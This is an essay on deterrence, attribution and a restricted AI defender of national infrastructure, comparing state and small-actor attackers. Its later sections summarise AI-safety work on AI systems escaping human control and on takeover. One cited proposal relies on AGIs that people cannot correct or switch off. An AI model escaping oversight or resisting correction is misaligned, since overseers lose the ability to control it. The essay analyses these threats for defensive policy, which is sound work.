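# Deterrence and attribution: how AI threats from states differ from those of small actors

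## What deterrence and attribution mean, and why AI defence raises the question

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the likely harm and risks to itself outweigh the benefits. For much of the Cold War, strategists had missile attacks in mind, and a state could hardly fire a missile at a large country without revealing where it came from. As William Lynn put it in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), a missile comes with a return address, but a computer virus generally does not.

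Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, was writing about a 2008 intrusion in which an infected flash drive carried hostile code into the networks of US Central Command. He wrote that investigators may need months to identify an attacker, if they can at all. Intruders often work through hijacked servers in neutral countries. Even if investigators identify a terrorist group, it may own nothing that the United States could strike in return. Lynn concluded that deterrence in cyberspace would have to rest more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation.

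Lynn was an official arguing for a strategy that his own department was building, and he gave no count of how many attackers stayed anonymous. Attribution was also less hopeless in his example than the phrase suggests, because he blamed the 2008 intrusion on a foreign intelligence agency, though he did not name the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ambiguous Attacks* reported that Lynn repeated the contrast in a later speech but added that the Pentagon was getting much better at identifying attackers, though the work was still laborious.

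Lynn's term "return address" is more useful if its meaning is broadened slightly to an identifiable home with things of value that retaliation can reach. An attacker can lack either part. A state that routes an intrusion through someone else's servers has cities, banks and power stations to lose, but its victim may not know which state was responsible. A terrorist group that claims an attack on video is easy to identify but may have nothing to hit.

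### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. The American strategist Glenn Snyder developed the distinction in a 1959 monograph and in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In the setting he studied, denial meant forces able to keep an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear weapons.

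The two differ in how believable they are and how much damage they do, as Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance and can estimate the likely damage from what it knows of the defending forces. Punishment would do far more damage, but the attacker has more reason to doubt it will come, because the defender may be unwilling to do something so destructive, especially if the attacker could respond in kind. Snyder warned that there is no absolutely sharp line between the two. Stubborn resistance also does damage. For example, an intruder thrown out of a network may lose tools that took months to build.

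Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to turn deterrence into a theory of bargaining, made a related distinction between brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force acts against an enemy's strength, so it can hold a border or disarm a soldier whatever the enemy wants. The power to hurt works only by influencing the enemy's choices, so Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that it needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. His example is a driver who hogs the road. The threat of a collision makes other drivers give way because they value their cars and their limbs, but it would have no effect on an unmanned vehicle.

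He added that the pain has to depend on what the other side does. A threat includes an assurance, often unspoken, that whoever holds back will not be harmed. In computer attacks, a defender that cannot tell one attacker from another has trouble giving that assurance.

Denial does not require the defender to know who is attacking. Repairing a software flaw, for example, stops a foreign army, a criminal gang or a teenager from exploiting it.

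### The basic condition

Punishment deters an attack when

q × C > B

where q is the probability that the defender identifies and punishes the attacker, C is the cost of the punishment to the attacker, and B is what the attacker expects to gain. Suppose the gain is worth 10 and the punishment would cost 50. The attacker then holds back only if it puts q above 20%.

That probability is the chance that the defender identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. Older work on deterrence worried that a defender might know who had attacked and still not dare to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) adds that the defender may not know who attacked, so the penalty must also be multiplied by the chance of correct attribution. If the defender identifies half of its attackers and punishes half of those it identifies,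 q is 25%, the expected penalty is 12.5, and the attack is not worthwhile. If it identifies only 30% of them and still punishes half of those, q falls to 15%, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, and the attack becomes worthwhile. The defender could threaten a harsher penalty to compensate, but harsher threats are usually less believable, so q may fall as C rises.

Misidentification, which means blaming the wrong party for an attack that did occur, also weakens deterrence. A state that expects a 10% chance of punishment for other people's attacks gains less by not attacking. With q at 25%, attacking raises its chance of punishment by only 15 percentage points, which is too little to deter it in the example above.

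Other versions of the condition exist. Yamashita gives one from the political scientist Alexander George:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the aggressor, R the further damage the aggressor risks, and B the benefit. George's version differs on the right-hand side, where the attacker gets the benefit only if no retaliation comes. That assumption fits an invasion, which a counter-attack may undo, better than a theft of secrets, since the thief keeps the secrets even if the victim retaliates. With a total penalty of 50 and a gain of 10, George's version puts the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attack at about 17% instead of 20%, so the choice between the two versions rarely changes the conclusion.

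All these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a government's forensic skill deters only attackers who know about it. This may be why Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, announced in 2012 that the United States could locate those who attacked it. If B is larger than any C the defender can threaten, the inequality fails even when q is 100%, and punishment cannot deter the attacker. Denial can still work, because an attack that will probably fail has a lower B.

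### What it takes to know who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it. In *Untangling attribution*, Clark and Landau (2010) objected to the popular wish for data on the internet to carry licence plates, arguing that "the attribution problem" is really several problems. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separated three possible answers to the question of who did it: a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. Which answer a government needs depends on what it plans to do, since identifying the machine is enough to block an attack but not to retaliate.

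When an AI system chooses its own targets, there is no person at the keyboard for investigators to identify. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of attribution for this case, each with its own legal test. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted. It requires several independent forensic clues that support the same conclusion, such as reused code or shared servers. Tracing an attack to a government's computers usually proves little, since someone else may have broken into them. Operational attribution establishes who deployed the system. It requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured the system and switched it on. Command attribution establishes who was responsible for the deployment. It requires evidence that the authorising commander knew, or should have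 known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful use.

Malik and colleagues applied the tests to three well-known operations. Stuxnet was a worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. NotPetya was a self-spreading program that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Volt Typhoon is a long-running intrusion into American infrastructure that the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed to China. The grades refer to the public record.

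| Level | Stuxnet (2010) | NotPetya (2017) | Volt Typhoon (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: which system acted | Strong | Resolved | Weak |
| Operational: who deployed it | Unsatisfied | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Command: who commanded it | Unsatisfied | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

A finding at one level does not carry over to the next. Code gets stolen, copied and sold, so the maker of a system may not be the one who ran it. A unit may deploy a system on its own initiative or go beyond its orders. Autonomy makes a commander's responsibility harder to establish, because the harmful act can come long after the decision to deploy, and he can say that he approved the system without knowing what it would do. That may be true, since a program that works at machine speed can finish the damage before it produces any information that would have warned him.

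The tests are strict, and a government weighing retaliation does not have to meet them. US prosecutors charged six named Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, but Malik and colleagues still count the operational level as undocumented because no authorisation record is public. CISA attributed Volt Typhoon to China on technical evidence that Malik and colleagues grade as weak. These grades are judgement calls. In a companion paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe technical attribution as comparatively strong across eleven operations, including Volt Typhoon.

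Deterrence between states avoids much of the difficulty at the third level. Both papers explain that, under the international rules on state responsibility, a state answers for what its own organs do, whether an officer or a machine took the final step. A victim that can show that a military cyber command ran the system therefore knows which state is responsible, even without knowing who gave the order. Establishing a state's responsibility is harder when it works through an outside group. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operations did not amount to the effective control that would make the state responsible for the group's acts. A victim may therefore correctly trace an attack to a small actor, meaning an individual or group that is not a state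 and has far fewer resources than one, and still miss the government behind it.

It is uncertain whether AI will make attribution easier or harder overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives reasons on both sides, though it offers arguments rather than measurements. AI can find patterns in scattered evidence that human analysts would miss, and could help identify the attacker sooner. But attackers who hand more of the work to AI leave fewer clues of their own, and attackers who all use the same tools look alike. AI could also help with a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's, by writing code in the style of a known hacking group. Investigators could still use motives, payments and the location of stolen data as evidence. This evidence seems more likely to expose a state in an open dispute with its victim than a few strangers with a grievance.

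### The restricted AI defender

A restricted AI defender is an AI system that helps defend a country under safety limits its makers have placed on its skills or its freedom to act. One might guard the control networks of a national power grid. It would read the traffic, repair flaws in the grid's software and cut off infected machines. Its makers would have tried to keep it from learning to write working attack code. It would have no access to networks outside the grid, and it would have to wait for a human engineer before shutting down a substation. An attacker's AI may have none of these limits.

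Preventing a system from finding flaws to exploit will probably make it worse at finding flaws to repair, because the two tasks take much the same skill. Waiting for an engineer also takes time, and Lynn wrote as early as 2010 that milliseconds can make a difference. He proposed letting automatic defences act at once under rules that people had set in advance. But he called writing those rules exceedingly difficult, because they have to distinguish a mere hacker from a criminal, a spy or an attack on the country.

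One reason to accept a weaker defender is that a system able to break into a rival's power grid can also break into its owner's. A thief might copy it, an insider might misuse it, or its training might have left it with aims its makers never intended. Another reason is that a defender free to strike back by itself could hit the wrong country within seconds of a false-flag attack, before any person had looked at the evidence.

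The makers also want a system that people can supervise. Nayak and colleagues score human control over autonomous cyber systems on five points: how well the deploying state understands the system, whether it can predict the system's actions, whether it can stop them, how much time it has to step in, and whether it can check the record afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, none of their eleven real operations scores above 0.66, while a hypothetical, well-governed defensive AI reaches 0.91. They chose the weights for illustration and nobody has built the hypothetical system, so the figures are weak evidence of what is achievable. The five points show what the restrictions are meant to secure, and at least two of them, the power to stop the system and the time to use it, conflict directly with speed.

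A country with such a defender needs to know how much the weakness matters. The first case is a peer state, a rival with military and AI resources comparable to the country's own. If the country relies on denial alone, its restricted AI defender must beat the rival's AI or at least come close, because denial sets one side's strength against the other's. Punishment is different because two sides that cannot overpower each other may both still be able to hurt each other. As Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." On that view, the defender could lose many contests as long as it protected the country's retaliatory capability, the means of striking back that survive an attack. That looks like a smaller task, though how much smaller depends on what the AI has to protect.

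The other question is whether the answer changes when the attacker is a small actor. Denial should be easier against a weaker attacker. Yet Lynn thought that a dozen determined programmers with one good vulnerability could threaten the US military's global logistics network, and such a group may be impossible to identify or locate. A surviving missile force is of little use against them, so the restricted AI defender may have to stop the attack rather than rely on retaliation to deter it.

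## Strategic argument: which attackers can be deterred

The inequality q × C > B assumes a single attacker who makes the calculation and can then call the attack off. Real attackers do not always fit that description. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, set out what must be true before punishment can deter a terrorist group, and nearly all of it applies to states as well. Together with Schelling's work on threats, their list gives five conditions:

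- The defender can identify the attacker.
- The attacker has something within the defender's reach, and values it more than what it expects to gain by attacking.
- The attacker weighs costs against benefits, and controls the people or machines that would carry out the attack.
- The attacker believes the threat.
- The attacker expects the defender to spare it if it holds back.

The third condition requires that the prospect of bad consequences affect the attacker's decisions, but the attacker need not be perfectly rational. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that threats don't work on someone who cannot hear them, understand them or control himself. He compared threatening such a person to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor.

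The fifth condition is assurance, which, as Schelling noted, has to accompany a threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat it as just as necessary as the threat. But whatever a government does to make its threat more frightening tends to make its promise of restraint harder to believe, a problem Pauly (2025) calls the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*.

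### A peer state

A peer state is easier to identify than most attackers, at least after a large attack. It can hide behind hijacked servers for a while, but it cannot relocate, so investigators have years to work on the case. A major attack is also likely to come during a dispute, which narrows the list of suspects. How often victims actually identify the state behind an intrusion is an empirical question.

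A state also has a great deal to lose, and its leaders normally want to stay in office.

Leaders' control over their weapons is less certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites a claim that for much of the Cold War American commanders several ranks down had authority to launch nuclear weapons. He also notes that the plotters of the August 1991 Moscow coup at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Threatening a country's leaders does little to deter an officer, or an AI system, that can attack without their consent.

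Whether a state believes a threat depends on what the defender has at stake. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. The same doubt allows below-threshold attacks, which are so limited that the attacker does not believe the defender will retaliate seriously. A rival that would never dare to black out a country may still steal files from its power company every week, because it does not expect the thefts to start a war.

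A state can satisfy the first four conditions and still attack because it expects to be punished whether or not it does. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, uses Japan in 1941 as an example. The United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut off the supply. Japanese diplomats offered concessions in August and September, and President Roosevelt responded with further conditions. On November 26 he made ten more demands. Japan's leaders decided that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they attacked a country they knew to be stronger. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains that war. Washington was also trying to make Japan change its behavior, which is harder than persuading a state not to act. Still, the threat did not deter Japan, a state that was easy to identify and had an enormous amount to lose.

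Technology can have the same effect. Bostrom imagines a world in which either nuclear power could easily track the other's missile submarines and destroy all its weapons in one surprise strike. Whoever struck first would survive, so each side would have reason to do so. He notes that American war plans leaned much more towards a first strike before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired forces that could survive one.

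The threat of punishment most reliably deters a peer state considering a large, open attack on a defender that can still hit back and does not seem about to strike first. It is least reliable against small intrusions and frightened governments.

### Anonymous, ideological and suicidal attackers

An anonymous attacker may have savings, a home and a strong wish to avoid prison, but attack because he thinks nobody will find him. In the earlier example, he attacks if he thinks the chance of punishment is below 20%. If the gain were worth 1 instead of 10, a 2% chance would be enough to stop him. Anonymity therefore matters most when the attacker also expects to gain a lot. When the expected gain is small, even a low chance of punishment can deter him, which is how police deter many would-be criminals without catching every one. Trager and Zagorcheva also make this comparison.

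Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for finding the attacker. Pauly notes that if robbers faced the death penalty, more of them might murder their victims. He also cites research finding that even if capital punishment deters a first murder, it does not deter a second, because the killer already faces the maximum penalty. Similarly, if a hacker believes he already faces the maximum penalty for his first attack, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stop.

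Ideological attackers are often easy to identify, and some publish their reasons. They fail the second condition because they value the goal more than anything the defender can take away. Trager and Zagorcheva define motivation as the weight a person gives to political goals compared with life, liberty, property and social standing. If the goal is worth 1,000 to someone and everything else he has is worth 50, he still comes out ahead even if he is certain to be caught. He is undeterrable, meaning that his gain from attacking exceeds any punishment the defender can threaten. He may even want the retaliation, since a response that kills bystanders can bring his cause new recruits. In that case C is negative, and a bigger threat makes the attack more attractive.

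A suicidal attacker already expects to die, so a threat to his life or liberty gives him no further reason to hold back. *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape, 2003) contrasts Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, with the hijackers of September 11. McVeigh's capture and conviction gave Americans some reason to hope that people with similar views would be deterred, but the hijackers' deaths did not.

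Schelling retells a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* that shows how little attribution helps here. A chemist who makes bombs for anarchists walks past the London police every day with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. The police know who he is and what he does, but he deters them from acting because they believe he would blow himself up and kill them too.

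One person can have all three traits, but each calls for a different remedy. Better detective work would deter attackers who rely on not being found. It would stop the other two kinds only if it led the police to them before they struck.

### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, say from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. He concludes that many cities would have been destroyed. He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause destruction on that scale, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Among billions of people, some will therefore want to do it, and if the weapon is easy enough to make, some of them will have it.

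Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion people. He writes that, given a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

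Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess, and he offers no data for it. He also lists extortion as a motive, but extortionists want to live to spend the money, so certain capture should deter them. Bostrom says that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would commit malicious hacking, so the residual is only a small part of the hacking threat. But the argument holds even if his estimate is far too high. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, about 80 people would remain, which is far too many when a weapon could kill millions.

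Bostrom also expects little from attempts to shrink the residual, the group of people willing to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how many willing people a catastrophe would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the residual would then avert the catastrophe in only about 5% of cases, because halving covers about 0.3 of the six powers of ten in that range. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%. In his reply, Ćirković nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. That could be worth doing for other reasons, but it would have to work almost perfectly to remove this danger.

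Bostrom favors policing intensive enough to catch people while they are still preparing an attack. This is a form of denial, and he admits that the surveillance it requires could help a tyrant.

### Trager and Zagorcheva's reply

Trager and Zagorcheva argued against official doctrine. The American national security strategy of 2002 declared that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, and *Global Counterterrorism* quotes President Bush saying something similar in 2006. The usual reasons were that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die and that they have no known location to retaliate against. Trager and Zagorcheva think the claim about irrationality is mostly wrong and the one about location is overstated. They take the willingness to die seriously and respond to it in several ways.

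Deterrence can target the people around an attacker. A large attack needs leaders, suppliers, recruiters and financiers, and not all of them want to die. A financier has bank accounts that can be frozen, and may care less about the cause than the bomber does. A government that shelters the group has a country to lose. It may still risk supporting small attacks, but helping with a very large one is much more dangerous, because a powerful victim will probably scale its response to the damage.

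Trager and Zagorcheva also argue that the threat of punishment deters more easily early in a plot, when success is less likely. Mohamed Atta was planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the September 11 attacks as early as 1996. At each stage, a participant compares the risk of punishment with the value of the attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose success is worth 10 to him and punishment is worth -50. On the last day, with an 80% chance of success, the attack is worth 8, so the threat deters him only if he thinks the probability of punishment is above 16%. Years earlier, when the chance of success is perhaps 10%, the attack is worth 1, and a probability just above 2% is enough. The weakness of this argument, which Trager and Zagorcheva admit, is that early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

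Their most original argument concerns people who really would die for their cause. Threatening their lives doesn't deter them, but a state can threaten the cause, which they care about more than anything else. It can send money and weapons to the government they are fighting, press others to make no concessions, or block their fundraising, all without finding a single member of the group. The more strongly they are motivated, the more painful this threat is.

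The threat works only if the state also has something to offer. Most of the 42 groups then on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations were mainly fighting local wars in which the United States had little stake, so it could offer to stay out of those wars as long as the groups left Americans alone and did not help al-Qaida. The state must be able to withdraw what it offers, so releasing prisoners gives it little leverage afterwards.

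Trager and Zagorcheva give Hezbollah as an example of partly successful deterrence. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, about 400,000 people fled, and hundreds of rockets still fell on northern Israel. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. The limits appeared to be holding fairly well when Trager and Zagorcheva wrote, but in July 2006 Israel and Hezbollah went to war.

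Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines and had let foreign militants train in its camps. The Philippine army overran its headquarters in 2000 without ending the rebellion. After September 11, the United States threatened to list the group as a terrorist organization and withhold $30 million in aid from its region. In November 2002, the group promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a smaller kidnapping gang. Force had achieved less against Abu Sayyaf. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the bombings continued.

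The Moro case is better evidence than most because the group had worked with al-Qaida before, so it clearly had some wish to work with them. But it is only one case, and the group had territory, a spokesman and demands that Manila was willing to discuss. The change was also slower than the promise suggests, since in October 2003 the American ambassador was still warning the group to cut its ties or lose the aid.

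Trager and Zagorcheva also concede that a group cannot be deterred if it is highly motivated and wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants, because there is nothing to bargain over. They thought that only parts of al-Qaida fitted this description for the United States. Such a group might still pause its attacks if it feared retaliation, but only to prepare a larger one. They call this temporary deterrence, and because of it, a few years without attacks are weak evidence that a threat is working.

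### Pape on the bomber and the organisation

Pape's study supports part of this reply. He collected every suicide attack he could find in the world's news media from 1980 to 2001. Of the 188 attacks, 179 belonged to organised campaigns and nine were isolated. He argues that, whatever the bombers' own motives, the people who recruited and sent them had political aims and timed the attacks accordingly. For example, Hamas held back in the spring of 1995 while others negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. It attacked that summer when it thought Israel was stalling, and stopped after the withdrawal sped up. One of its leaders, Mahmud al-Zahar, then explained, "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations."

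An organisation that calculates in this way may be deterrable even when the bomber is not, though Pape does not draw that conclusion. He recommends border defences and other homeland security, which are forms of denial, and doubts that either military action or concessions would achieve much alone. His table also gives grounds for caution about punishment. Six of the eleven finished campaigns brought some concession from the target, so the leaders had often calculated that attacking would work. Another campaign, in which Hamas killed 58 people in early 1996, was revenge for an Israeli assassination. In that case, punishing the organisation led to more attacks.

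Pape's data also cannot show what leads groups to choose suicide attacks, because he collected only suicide attacks, as Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*. Pape had argued that foreign occupation raises the risk of such attacks. Ashworth and colleagues calculated that his data were consistent with occupation lowering the probability that an attack is a suicide attack by as much as 96 percentage points, or raising it by as much as 94. Their criticism does not affect his count of organised campaigns. But his data exclude attacks that threats prevented, so they cannot show how often such organisations are deterred.

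### Which attackers the reply misses

Deterrence works best against groups that resemble small governments, with leaders, money, backers and an aim that someone could grant or block. It can also work against suicide bombings when such a group sends the bomber, because the group can decide not to send him. It can work against an ideological movement if the movement wants something a state can withhold.

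This argument hardly applies to the lone anonymous attacker. He has no financier to frighten and no commander who might call him off. If he has announced no aim, the defender does not know what to threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva's argument that highly motivated people fear for their cause does not help against someone whose cause is unknown, or who has none. Only 5% of the suicide attacks Pape counted were isolated, but in that period killing large numbers of people usually took a group.

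Bostrom and his opponents disagree mainly about whether a large attack takes a network of people. Trager and Zagorcheva assume it does, and most of their argument about fearful supporters depends on that assumption. Bostrom's thought experiment drops it by supposing a weapon that one person could make alone. If AI systems could take over the work of the planner, the technician and the supplier, a defender would lose the people it might have deterred. How far AI has replaced these people matters more to the argument than how fanatical the attackers are.

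Trager and Zagorcheva say that denial can work against all the groups they consider, including those that no threat can deter. Terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because these were easier targets than better-guarded buildings in the Middle East. Critics took this as proof that guards merely move the attack elsewhere. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that attackers forced onto less valuable targets gain less. This is a fair point, but people at those targets are still harmed, as they were in Nairobi.

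### Deterrable and undeterrable attackers

Punishment can deter some states and some small actors, but not others. It is therefore more exact to divide attackers by whether punishment can deter them than by whether they are states. Some policy proposals instead start from the claim that non-state actors cannot be robustly deterred.

| | Punishment can deter | Punishment cannot deter |
|---|---|---|
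| States | A peer state considering an open attack on a defender that can strike back | A state that expects punishment whatever it does, or believes it can destroy the defender's retaliatory capability first |
| Small actors | A group with territory, backers or an aim that a state can block; an individual who fears prison and expects to be found | A lone attacker whom nobody can identify; an individual who values the goal above all he could lose, or who intends to die and answers to no organisation |

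Most states can probably be deterred most of the time, and the actors Bostrom worries about are nearly all individuals or small groups, so the old distinction between states and small actors is still a reasonable first guess. But a defender that assumes no small actor can be deterred gives up leverage over groups like the Moro front, and one that trusts every state to be cautious may frighten a rival into attacking.

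Better attribution can deter attackers who fear prison and whose only protection is anonymity, but it won't deter those who accept the punishment in advance. Until investigators can identify the anonymous attackers, a restricted AI defender has to stop both kinds.

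## Strategic argument: must a defending AI win, or only keep retaliation possible?

A restricted AI defender that relies on denial starts at a disadvantage. Two writers on AI safety have asked how well restricted AI can compete with unrestricted AI. Both were considering AI systems that escape human control, so their answers need some adjustment before they apply to rival states.

### Can well-behaved AI hold its own?

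Paul Christiano supposes that humans and the AI systems loyal to them hold 99% of the world's resources, and that AI systems with other aims hold the remaining 1%. The humans can expect to keep their share if what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a name taken from game theory, is true. Under this assumption, for any strategy a hostile AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. The humans could then split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the hostile AI. Each group would do as well as the AI does, so together they would end up with 99% of the influence.

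Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail, but he still finds it a good enough approximation to reason with. For example, an AI that needs neither food nor clean air can threaten to release a plague, while humans cannot make the same threat. Someone who does not care whether the world survives can also take gambles that everyone else has to refuse.

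Safety restrictions break the assumption more directly, because they rule out strategies the defender could otherwise use. An AI that guards a power grid but is not allowed to write attack code cannot break into an intruder's servers in return, and it loses time if it has to wait for an engineer. Giving it more computers does not lift the restriction. Human supervision also puts the defender at a disadvantage, even when the humans can see what is going wrong. One of Christiano's readers compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can tell that the program is getting the better position, but he can only respond by letting another program choose his moves.

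Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defence, the good ones have limited resources, and people do not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity or international coordination would be enough. The remedies he considers include forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI, and relying on friendly AGIs that act without restrictions and that people cannot correct or switch off.

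The law also restricts a defending AI. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a defensive AI has a legal owner who must answer for what it does, while a hostile one can spread to any server it hacks. The defender gets some advantages in return, such as legal income and help from the police. But the essay argues that if an attacker can win in even one field that is sufficient for a takeover, the defender loses despite succeeding in all the others. It rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present and computer security as moderately favouring it, though it calls these ratings speculative.

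Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with air filters and pathogen sensors by then. This argument is reasonable for a plague but weaker for an invasion, since a country with clean air and a secure power grid can still lose a war to a much larger army of drones.

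All of these arguments are about denial and leave out punishment. That may be reasonable for an AI outside human control, which might not respond to threats at all, as Generous, Cook and Pruet warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A peer state does respond to threats, so Byrnes's pessimism applies more easily to small actors that can't be deterred than to governments.

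### One rival state and fifty small attackers

Suppose a peer state's attacks succeed 90% of the time against a restricted AI defender. The state values success at 100 and would lose 1,000 from retaliation. Its expected gain before counting retaliation is 90, so under the basic condition for deterrence, the attack becomes unattractive once the state thinks retaliation is more than 9% likely, even though the defender would lose nine contests out of ten.

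A much better defending AI would add little to deterrence. If it stopped half of the attacks instead of a tenth, the probability of punishment needed to deter the state would fall from 9% to 5%. Weakening the punishment would matter far more. If retaliation inflicted a loss of only 50 on the attacker, even certain punishment would not outweigh an expected gain of 90.

Suppose that small actors who can't be deterred attempt something catastrophic 50 times a year, and that the defender has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds.

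| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% |

To cut the yearly risk to 5%, a defender must therefore let through about one attempt in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. Even then, the chance of at least one successful attempt over ten years is about 40%.

The outcomes of real attempts would be correlated. If all 50 groups rely on the same software flaw, they may all succeed or all fail depending on whether the defender has repaired it. In the extreme case, all 50 would succeed in one year out of 100, and none would succeed in the other 99. If attackers also learned from each other's failures, later attempts would be harder to stop.

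The defender could also reduce the number of attempts. If there were five a year instead of 50, stopping 99% of them would cut the risk to 5%. Arresting plotters early or deterring their suppliers could therefore reduce the risk as much as a tenfold improvement in the AI.

### What the defender must still do against a peer

The chance of punishment has to remain at 9% even during an attack by an opponent who wants to reduce it to zero. So the defender has to protect the weapons and the means of ordering their use, detect the attack, help identify the attacker, and leave people enough time to decide whether to retaliate.

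Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described the first of these jobs in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American nuclear command and communications network consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network. Even delaying orders might give an attacker time to hunt down missiles. An AI that can only find and repair flaws would be useful here, and Lalwani recommends that governments search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

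Protecting the network is still a contest between defender and attacker, but the defender's odds are much better than in ordinary computer security, where an attacker usually needs only one way in. To prevent retaliation, the attacker has to block every channel that could carry a launch order. If there are ten independent channels and the attacker has an 80% chance of cutting each one, the chance that it cuts all ten is only about 11%. This depends on the channels being independent, which is why states run them on different frequencies and software. The attacker also cannot rehearse the attack. Winter-Levy noted that testing malicious code on a rival's real nuclear network could look like the start of a war, and that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

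Detection has to avoid false alarms as well as missed attacks. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists broken encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence, because an enemy that can read a country's messages may also be able to forge them. A forged order or warning could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Missile attacks are fairly easy to attribute. Generous and colleagues observe that nobody can expect to fire a nuclear weapon anonymously, because satellites detect launches and nuclear debris can be analyzed. To identify the source of a computer attack, a restricted AI defender could preserve records and compare the intruder's methods with earlier cases. In the example above, the rival is deterred if it believes there is more than a 9% chance that the defender will identify it and retaliate.

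Restrictions are an advantage only in the last job. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which nuclear stability depends. A system that must wait for a person at least keeps that person involved. But a country can safely wait only if its forces can survive the first blow. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. He does not have to decide within the half-hour a missile takes to arrive.

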